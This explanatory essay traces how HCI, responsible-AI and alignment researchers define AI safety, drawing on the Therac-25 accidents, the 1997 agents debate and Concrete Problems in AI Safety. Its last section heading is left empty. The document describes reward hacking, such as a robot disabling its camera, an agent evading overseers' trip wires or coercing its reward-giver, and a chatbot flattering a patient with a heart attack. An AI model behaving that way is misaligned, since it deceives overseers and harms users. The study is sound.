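# How human-computer interaction and technical alignment research came to define AI safety differently

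## Three research communities and their meanings of safety

AI safety is research on how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but the term has no settled definition. At least three research communities study how AI systems harm people, and they mean different things by "safe". Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study how people use computers and how to design for that use. Responsible AI, which many sources call AI ethics, deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and social harm. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, and many worry most about future systems far more capable than today's.

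Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's borders shape what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians treat as experts. When a government founds a safety institute or a foundation announces safety grants, its working definition of "safety" helps determine who gets the jobs and the money.

The three communities have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces alignment work to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine more intelligent than people could end human life; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into an agenda for engineers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recount that responsible AI grew out of older studies of technology and society, and gathered pace once deployed systems began to cause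 visible, documented harm. Accounts of HCI's origin differ. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, places it in psychology, while Bo and colleagues place it in the quantitative tradition of computer science and engineering, where they say qualitative methods were accepted only after their advocates pushed for them.

### One chatbot, three failures

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website to help patients decide whether they need a doctor. A woman describes chest pain, and the chatbot replies, fluently and with no sign of doubt, that she has probably strained a muscle. She stays home, but the pain was caused by a heart attack.

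An HCI researcher looks at how the patient interacted with the system. The patient mistook a guess for a diagnosis, and nothing in the wording or layout warned her against it. HCI researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) tells designers to assume that users will make mistakes and use systems in unintended ways, and to prevent harm anyway. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) includes user alerts, tolerance of error and support for people's awareness of their situation among its safety measures, and confusion and mental overload among the harms.

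A responsible-AI researcher asks whether a man would have received the same answer. If the chatbot learned from medical records in which doctors had underrated women's chest pain, its errors would harm women more than men, and no single conversation would reveal the pattern. The researcher sees this failure as an injustice to a group, and soon examines the roles of the people who chose the records, bought the system and gave patients no way to complain.

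The alignment researcher wants to know what goal the training instilled. Suppose the developer rewarded the model for replies that users rated highly. Reassured people give high ratings, so the model learned to reassure users and pursues their approval rather than their health, which was the clinic's goal. In this case, the gap between the intended goal and the learned one leads to one death. Alignment researchers worry more about the same gap in a system that its overseers can no longer correct.

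All three descriptions can be true of the same reply, but each calls for a different fix, and none of the fixes solves the other problems. A warning under the answer leaves the error rates for men and women unequal. A model with equal error rates can still flatter everyone alike. Patients can still misread a model that does aim to benefit their health.

The concerns overlap more than this division of labour suggests. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by US state committees with HCI and related papers from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from published work. Of those papers, 70% mention discrimination and toxicity, 48% mention AI that pursues its own goals or comes into conflict with human ones, and only 32% mention over-reliance, the failure one would expect HCI to focus on. These figures need some care because papers enter a risk catalogue for listing risks, and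 naming a risk takes far less work than studying it. Even so, they suggest that people near HCI have heard of the alignment community's central worry.

### The definition from safety science

Engineers defined safety long before chatbots existed. In safety science, the discipline behind the safety standards for industries such as transport and energy, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment in a stated context of use. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) calls this the dominant definition in industry, though not the only one in the discipline. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety similarly, as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health.

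In this tradition, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Almost no useful machine has zero risk, so whether a machine counts as safe depends largely on which risks are "unacceptable", and no instrument can measure acceptability. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, treats it as a social judgement in which the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part.

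The context matters just as much, because this definition applies to a particular use of a language model, such as the clinic's use of it for patients with chest pain, and not to the model alone. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, concludes that nobody can assure the safety of AI without considering an intended use. This makes the definition harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a brake controller, because the model's developers often avoid naming a use. The clinic knows the use, but, as Habli observes of such buyers, it often lacks the access to the model and its training data that it would need to estimate the likelihood of harm.

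Of the three failures, the heart attack plainly counts under this meaning of safety because it is bodily harm. The HCI researcher's explanation also fits well. Safety engineers have long worried that crowded displays slow pilots' reactions, and accident analysts have examined the operator's screen along with the machinery, as they did with the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s. Discrimination fits less neatly, but Habli regards it as serious whether it is classed as a safety or an ethics problem, and wants safety engineers to consider it where it is causally relevant to their work.

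*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classes "value alignment" as a system requirement, a statement of what stakeholders want the system to do, and not as a safety property. A system can do exactly what its owner intends and still hurt people. If a clinic's real aim is to cut appointments, a chatbot that tells heart patients to go back to bed is doing what the clinic intended. The objection seems right about alignment with an owner's intent. It has less force against those who fear a system too powerful to correct, because such a system's departure from its intended goal would itself be the hazard, and the harm to human health would be total.

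### How the word widened

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers to extend system safety beyond physical harm. Fearnley and Habli analyse the result as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual broadening of concepts to do with harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, directed at someone weaker. The concept spread horizontally to new kinds of conduct, such as shunning a colleague or tormenting someone online, and vertically to milder conduct, such as a single, unintentional unkind act.

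Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded along both axes. Horizontally, it now includes two kinds of harm that safety engineers had treated as peripheral or had not treated at all. These are systemic injustice and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The discussion paper for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, placed bias and disruption to labour markets under safety. Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has fallen. Trauma and severe psychological injury always counted, but researchers now also propose safety tests for a chatbot's effect on mood, loneliness and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this change to the technology. Unlike a nuclear plant's control system, a chatbot can talk every night with a depressed teenager, for whom effects that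 would be mild for most users may be grave.

Their evidence is a contrast between the engineering definition and recent statements about AI. They do not count usage year by year, and they acknowledge that part of the change comes from moving the word from one setting to another. Extinction entered the engineers' concept of safety late, whereas the alignment community started with it, according to *Alignment and Safety, Part One: What Is AI Safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a long-time member of that community. The post dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and describes it as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by adding ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some members later promoted the phrase "existential safety" to undo the dilution.

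Critics object to the widening of safety for different reasons. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the US workplace-safety agency to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers. Others object to the inclusion of extinction and to the philosophical movements that came with it. Fearnley and Habli decline to call the creep progress or regress. The benefits they see are risk assessments that cover more of what a system does and pressure on developers to specify which harms they have addressed. One drawback they identify is "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety.

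Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on bias and privacy as fully as work on rogue machines. They think many safety researchers would accept it if asked, but in practice use a narrower one that favours catastrophes, future systems or the methods of safety engineering. They defend the broad definition on practical grounds, arguing that it would make funders and governments compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits.

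For a funder, that is a good argument, but it helps less with certifying the clinic's chatbot, because an inspector needs to know which harms to test for and who is responsible for each. Fearnley and Habli want to keep some distinction between safety, ethics and governance for roughly that reason.

### Boundary work

Sociologists of science have studied disputes of this sort for decades. One of them, Thomas Gieryn, coined the term "boundary work" for what people say and do to mark who and what belongs to a field. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he examined how scientists themselves distinguish science from non-science when authority or money depends on the distinction, rather than searching for the essence of science as philosophers had.

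He found that scientists draw boundaries for three reasons. The first is to expand their authority into territory that others hold. John Tyndall, who lectured for the Royal Institution in Victorian London, competed with the clergy and engineers for public esteem. Tyndall presented science as factual and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as pure and theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering, which was visibly more useful. The second reason is to expel rivals. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept phrenologists, who read character from the bumps of the skull, out of lecture halls and learned societies. Physiological psychology later absorbed some phrenological ideas without admitting the phrenologists. The third reason is to protect autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. In 1982, when US officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military,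 a National Academy of Sciences panel answered that university science was basic research and that the leaks came from espionage and equipment sales. The same panel reminded legislators how much American technology owed to basic research.

Gieryn expected the pattern to hold between specialties within science too, and AI research probably offers examples. Defining safety as the reduction of every harm from AI also claims a larger territory for safety researchers. The LessWrong post gives an example of expulsion, quoting a researcher who works on the topic but insists "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". According to the post, the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. A developer who blamed the chest-pain case on user error would be protecting autonomy. None of this implies bad faith. Gieryn stressed that science really is both pure and applied, and that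 Tyndall merely chose the description that suited his purpose at the time.

### Safety as a boundary object

Groups can also cooperate across a boundary without reaching consensus. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908 with Joseph Grinnell as its director. Grinnell wanted evidence about evolution and habitat, and he depended on amateur collectors, patrons, university administrators and hired field hands to get it. They had other purposes and did not need to share his theory to work with him.

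Star and Griesemer credit this partly to "boundary objects", which several groups share loosely while each gives them a precise meaning of its own. Everyone at the museum could recognise the same species of bird or the same California terrain, and each group could use it for its own purposes. Star and Griesemer give equal credit to standard methods, such as Grinnell's exacting rules for collecting and labelling, which made a specimen useful to a zoologist whatever the collector had wanted from it.

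*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that AI safety is a boundary object, a term that different groups share but interpret differently. Its main examples are two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights follows conventional safety science and includes discrimination among the harms to prevent in normal use. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, chiefly concerned models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet the standards of either document while failing those of the other. A 2023 presidential order used "safety" to cover civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity together. Wang welcomes this looseness in one respect, because it keeps open the question "safety for whom?". Those who fear extinction answer "everyone", which can obscure the people whom automated welfare or hiring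 systems already harm. But the looseness also allows US export controls on chips to pass as safety measures, although Wang sees them as mostly about competition with China.

The argument shows that the groups share the word and give it different local meanings, but it is weaker support for the claim that they cooperate. Groups can all endorse one presidential order without having worked together. Cooperation at the museum depended on Grinnell's rules as well as on the birds, and AI safety has few comparable rules. Bo and colleagues report that the qualitative and participatory methods common in AI ethics have developed largely in parallel to AI safety research.

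Neither theory can settle who is right. Gieryn explains the phrenologists' exclusion by the anatomists' interests, and his explanation would be much the same if bumps on the skull did reveal character. Star and Griesemer deliberately give no group's viewpoint priority over another's. Whether over-trusted chatbots or runaway ones deserve more attention depends on how likely and severe the harms are, and on what anyone can do about them.

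### Signs of integration

Four kinds of evidence can indicate that separate communities have begun to work as one, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A shared venue is weak evidence that research communities collaborate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways in which AI ethics and AI safety researchers respond to the tension between their fields: they attack each other, ignore each other, coexist separately, or try to bridge the gap while admitting what they cannot reconcile. In the third, which they call compartmentalised coexistence, the groups attend the same conference and speak on parallel panels but avoid the hard questions, and a reader of the conference programme could not distinguish this from real collaboration.

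Shared authors and citations are somewhat better evidence of how close two groups are. Co-authors have to agree on a text, and analysts can count joint papers to map co-authorship networks. But people cite work they have barely read or want to attack, and one prolific author who publishes in both groups can make them look closer than they are.

A borrowed method is stronger evidence, because it means that one community accepts another's way of finding out that it is wrong. In an example from Bo and colleagues, developers of explainable AI assumed that people would work better with a model if they could see its reasons, but experiments with users then found that explanations can increase over-reliance and make decisions worse. However, a community can borrow a method without adopting its purpose. Bo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on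 people's judgements of its outputs, treats those people as a training signal and does not study them.

The strongest evidence is a case in which one community's findings changed another's decision about a system. For example, the clinic's supplier might hold back the chatbot because researchers had observed patients misreading it, or retrain the model because auditors had found that it served women worse. Such cases are hard to document because companies seldom publish their full reasons for a decision. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one involves a change that a patient would notice.

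### Whether there was a union to split

There is little evidence that AI and HCI were ever one field that later split. Grudin, who spent years as an HCI researcher inside AI groups, noted that both fields claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders, and wondered why no hybrid had emerged in half a century. Grudin attributes this to different ambitions and timescales. AI researchers pursued a distant vision on expensive machines, while HCI researchers improved equipment already in wide use. The two fields also competed for resources, and HCI flourished when AI was out of favour.

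Safety and ethics don't seem to have once been a single community either. In a July 2023 post, the opening of which OODA Loop reprinted, the linguist Emily Bender rejected talk of a "schism" between them as ahistorical. According to the LessWrong post, from the opposite camp, people once lumped AI ethics under "short-term safety" although the fields were "almost entirely separate". That critics on both sides deny a common past deserves some weight. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas do describe AI ethics and AI safety as "overlapping communities", but communities can overlap without ever having been one.

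HCI is also missing from most measurements of how these research communities differ. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 drawn from an earlier collection of safety papers and from safety laboratories and researchers. Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 experts in their survey into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers, with no separate category for HCI. The differences between safety and ethics research are therefore much better documented than those between either field and HCI.

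## The Therac-25 accidents and the 1997 debate over software agents

HCI's concern with safety is older than the alignment community. Part of it comes from fatal accidents in which trained people used a computer as they had learned to. One of the most widely cited cases is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that is known to have massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and company letters. Nancy Leveson was a software-safety researcher, and Clark Turner was a lawyer and her doctoral student. Neither came from HCI, and their conclusions only partly fit HCI's concerns.

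The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25 to work in two modes. For shallow tumours it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it fired an electron beam with about a hundred times the current at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, and a filter evened out the X-ray beam. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position, neither the target nor the filter stood between the patient and the beam.

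On AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, the computer only added convenience. The hardware could run without it and had its own interlocks, devices that block the beam when something is out of place. AECL left many of these interlocks off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks, in a program that one person had written over several years. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

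### The data-entry sequence at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for an electron treatment of 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She then hit the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and went into a "treatment pause", the milder of its two kinds of shutdown. The dose display showed that the patient had received 6 units of the 202 requested. She pressed "P", for proceed, as she normally did after a pause.

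The first shot had felt like an electric shock or hot coffee on the patient's back, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor had no power and the audio monitor did not work. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died of the effects five months later.

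Leveson and Turner trace the overdose to a timing fault in the software. After the operator filled in the prescription, one part of the program looked up the beam settings for the chosen mode and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for corrections throughout, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. A correction made later in those eight seconds appeared on the screen but did not register in that part of the program. A different part did read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software did not check them against the turntable's position.

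AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault at the hospital. The centre ruled that out and resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received an overdose to the side of his face that killed him within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only when they edited quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

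The messages gave operators little help. Some consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A sheet on the machine described number 54 as "dose input 2", and an AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The reading at Tyler was low because the overdose had saturated the chambers that measured the beam. Operators had also learned to disregard interruptions. One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that, after her training, she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

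AECL had been giving hospitals the same assurance. After the first known accident, in Marietta, Georgia, its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the failure he had asked about could not happen. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, they suspected a faulty switch and modified it, although they could not reproduce the fault. They then announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a strange burn a few months later, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it. A physicist there later wrote that the claimed improvement had kept the staff from suspecting an overdose. According to Hager, AECL told him after the first Tyler accident that it knew of no overexposures.

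### Why the investigators named no single cause

Most earlier accounts blamed only a software error. Leveson and Turner thought this was misleading and even dangerous, and their best evidence is the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class arrived. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the same bug that had killed patients in Tyler. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", and safety science likewise insists on a stated context of use.

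Leveson and Turner found "human error" no more useful as an explanation, because it covers nearly everything, including a designer's failure to provide a backup. If software alone were the cause, they argue, the only remedies would be perfect software, which nobody can write, or no software at all. In January 1987 a different bug caused an overdose to a second patient at Yakima, so fixing the Tyler bug would not have been enough. The causes they list include missing interlocks, poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates, and the company's lack of a procedure for following up injury reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar view and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final repairs also included a circuit to cut off the beam after a single pulse, readable error messages, and a rule that operators re-enter all settings after any dose-related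 stop.

Their judgment that the interface was "really a side issue in the accidents" is less welcome to HCI. It is fair for the first shot at Tyler, which a clearer message could not have prevented. It seems too strong for the shots that followed, because operators could resume after a pause by pressing "P", which made it normal to fire again. At Hamilton the operator did so four times while the display showed "no dose". Ed Miller of the FDA gave the interface more weight. The first lesson of his 1987 paper on the accidents was that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with safety. AECL had added the return-key shortcut because operators complained that data entry took too long, so a designer who simply gave users what they asked for would have made the same mistake.

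Leveson (2017) returned to the case thirty years later in *The Therac-25*. Her design rule for this conflict was to make it easy to reach or keep a safe state and hard to do anything that could lead out of one. She also reported that software engineers still worked too little with human-factors engineers, who fit machines to the people operating them, and that operators still took the blame for confusing designs.

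### Direct manipulation against agents

The Therac-25 turned on its beam only when an operator gave the command. In the 1990s, some researchers wanted software to act without waiting for a command. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the idea twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI, the main HCI conference. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

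Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, plotted by age and by the time officials took to reach a decision. Unexpected lines on it looked like a programming error but turned out to represent a group of youths brought in on the same day in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. His main argument was that people who control a system can take responsibility for what they do with it, whereas words like "intelligent" and "autonomous" encourage them to blame the computer. In its press release, ACM (1997), the computing society behind CHI, described his side more simply as believing that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

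Maes argued that the conditions direct manipulation was designed for no longer held. Twenty years earlier, a typical user was a professional who had personally put every file on the machine. By 1997, people faced a web that changed constantly and had no structure for an interface to display, and many of them could not program a video recorder. She said that people with too much to do delegate, and that software agents would let them delegate to a program that learned their interests and worked while they did other things. In Kasbah, one of her group's systems, a student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album for $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out until two months were nearly up. She compared this to hiring a car mechanic, where the customer doesn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job gets done.

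Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less about design than their slogans suggested. Maes said that agents complement a good interface and that users must understand them and be able to take over. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath the surface, as in a car engine, so long as what the user saw stayed predictable. Maes also observed that they had studied different problems, since his users were mostly professionals with orderly data and hers were amateurs on the web. They still differed about responsibility. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but could not see why agents raised this problem more than other software did.

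An audience member then asked about medical systems and cockpits, where mistakes are urgent and serious. Maes replied that she had chosen applications in which errors do little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman called for predictable systems and thorough training, since people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed. He also warned that people will switch off automation they cannot predict, even when it might have helped.

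The Therac-25 accidents show a limit to Shneiderman's answer, because the Tyler operator's routine was well rehearsed and, as far as she could tell, predictable. His insistence that "either programmers or operators" cause computer failures is also narrower than Leveson and Turner's account, which includes managers and missing hardware. He came closer to their view in a note on the debate. A colleague had borrowed his autofocus camera and taken almost nothing but blurred pictures, and Shneiderman divided the responsibility among the colleague, himself for not explaining it, and perhaps the manufacturer for the camera's poor feedback.

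### Horvitz's reply to both

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought this was a false choice. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Several limit the damage when the software guesses wrong. The software should ask when unsure, do less when it knows less, and let the user start or stop it directly.

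The core of the proposal is a calculation. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that the user wants a service. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user does want it, compared with doing nothing, and *C* the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is the better choice when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* exceeds the threshold

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

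If opening an unwanted calendar window does a quarter as much harm as opening a wanted one does good, the software should open it whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 20%. If a wrong action does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99.9%. The software can also ask the user, which usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one. It should therefore do nothing below a lower threshold, act above an upper one, and ask in between.

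Horvitz's prototype, LookOut, applied this to email. It estimated from the text of a message whether the reader would want to schedule a meeting. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When it could not identify a day and time, it displayed the whole week and left the choice to the user. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users had taken longer to read them. Users could set the thresholds.

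This rule allows for both the initiative Maes wanted and the control Shneiderman wanted, and it explains why they could disagree little about films but much more about principle. When errors do little harm, the threshold for acting is low. But the rule depends on its inputs. AECL also had a probability, one in a hundred billion, and a decision rule using that figure would have approved the Therac-25. Horvitz also treated a machine's uncertainty about its user's goals as an interface design problem, 17 years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the alignment community its engineering agenda.

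### Separate funding and separate meetings

The debate brought together fields that otherwise had little contact. Grudin found that AI and HCI had little crossover until shortly before 2009. Funding was one reason. *About AI and HCI* (Nova, 2006) quotes an earlier article in which Grudin explains that AI relied heavily on government funding, while the research presented at CHI relied mainly on industry. The two fields therefore developed different priorities, methods and standards for judging results.

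Conferences also kept some of the two fields' questions apart. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents, in which Maes was taking part, had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. This is only his account, and Maes answered that the agent field was starting to take interfaces seriously. Twelve years later, Lieberman (2009), who had built one of the agents Maes described in the debate, still found prejudice in both fields, with HCI researchers considering AI unreliable and AI researchers considering interfaces merely cosmetic. The distance between the fields was decades old when the alignment community published its agenda, so a quarrel over human extinction cannot have caused it.

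### Human-centred AI

Shneiderman's side of the argument survives in human-centred AI, an approach that aims to strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) credits the approach's aim of making AI systems "reliable, safe, and trustworthy" to Shneiderman (2020) and Xu (2019). Safety here is, like reliability and trust, something a system should offer its users.

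In the 2026 handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu ties safety to human control. AI may act as both tool and collaborator, in Xu's view, but people must keep the leading role and the final say. The dangers described in the chapter include over-reliance, fading skills, and operators losing track of what an automated system is doing. Shneiderman objects even to calling AI a teammate, arguing that the word invites people to give up oversight. Xu considers this concern valid but keeps the idea of collaboration.

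The chapter defends human authority partly by predicting that AI will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations alone for the foreseeable future. That argument weakens as the technology improves. Shneiderman's argument from responsibility holds however good the machine is, because someone still has to answer for a decision. But human authority protects patients only when the person who holds it can tell what the machine is doing, and Leveson and Turner insist that operators cannot be expected to catch errors without some means of detecting them. The operator at Tyler had the final say over the beam, and she fired it again because the display showed that only 3% of the prescribed dose had been delivered.

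## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the alignment research agenda

Leveson and Turner blamed the Therac-25 deaths on the manufacturer's management, the machine's missing interlocks and its software together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gave alignment research its technical definition of safety, took a narrower view of accidents. It defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and wrote for other machine-learning researchers.

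This definition uses the designer's intention to decide what counts as an accident, so it excludes harm that the designer foresaw and accepted, as well as harm done by someone who misuses the system. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, security and misuse, but they engaged in a mild form of boundary work by listing these as related problems and leaving them out.

The paper then sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. A machine-learning system usually has an objective function, a formula that scores what the system does and is maximised in training. The designer may write the wrong formula, or may know the right one, or have someone to ask, but find it impractical to consult often. The formula may also be right while the system learns from too little data or from the wrong data. The paper derives five research problems from these possibilities and illustrates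 them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Suppose the robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot loses nothing by knocking the vase over and will do it if that saves a moment. This is a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need others for short-circuited sockets, damaged walls and whatever nobody had thought of. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with

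*d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀),

the distance between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. A robot trained this way would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive, but it is hard to say what "passive" means for a robot that is holding up a heavy box. The paper also considers penalising the robot's power to influence events. The best-known measure of that power fails, because it counts a button that cuts electricity to a million homes as a single bit of influence.

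Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If the designer rewards the use of bleach, because robots that clean more normally use more of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In one of a few real examples that already existed, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. One proposed defence was the "trip wire", a weakness planted so that overseers notice when an agent exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and misbehave elsewhere.

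Scalable oversight, which later became the subject of many experiments, concerns objectives that are right but take a lot of effort to check. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, and it could always do so correctly if it asked everyone in the office about every object. Amodei said in an interview with Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, that nobody would sell such a robot, and that he did not want one asking him questions every two minutes. The robot therefore has to learn from a few careful human judgments and many easily obtained clues, such as whether it can see dirt. In the experiment the paper suggests, an agent sees its reward in a random 10% of training episodes, and researchers check whether it learns nearly as fast as one that sees every reward. Horvitz's 1999 rule for when software should ask its user dealt with a similar trade-off, but the 170 references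 in *Concrete Problems* include nothing by Horvitz, Shneiderman or Leveson.

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can prevent a few disasters directly, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but only if they can list the dangers in advance. Researchers who study safe exploration look for more general methods, such as keeping the agent in situations where it can undo any mistake.

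Distributional shift occurs when the world in which a system works differs from the one in which it learned. Methods learned on a factory floor may damage an office, and a robot that has never met a pet may try to wash one with soap. Write *p*₀ for the distribution of cases in training and *p*₁ for the distribution in use. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on *p*₁ and can tell when it is performing badly. One method assumes that the inputs *x* change while the right answer *y* to any given input does not, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*₁(*y*|*x*). Each training example then gets the weight

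*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

If noisy recordings make up 2% of a speech recogniser's training data but 40% of its input in use, importance weighting counts each noisy recording 20 times in training. This assumes that the relationship between recordings and their correct transcripts is the same in both settings. Nobody can test that assumption without correct transcripts from the new setting, and a system that relies on it when it is false may fail without warning.

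### The people around the robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions people throughout, but in only a few roles. The designer's intentions determine which harmful results count as accidents, and the overseer is a slow and expensive source of correct rewards. Bystanders own the vases a cleaning robot might break and the phones it might throw away, and the robot should respect their interests. Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. One passage on reward hacking warns that an agent might gain by coercing or harming the person who supplies its reward.

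"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says little about users who misunderstand a system. Amodei and colleagues see relatively limited potential for harm in systems that only make recommendations, and worry more about systems that act directly on the world. HCI researchers would reject this, since a patient having a heart attack may stay at home because a system recommended it. The paper does mention a classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it, but the proposed remedy is a classifier that detects when it is uncertain. None of the proposed experiments would study how people behave.

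In exchange, researchers got problems they could start studying immediately in a simulator. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a task from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite of small simulated worlds. In this task, an agent must get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the name "AI safety"

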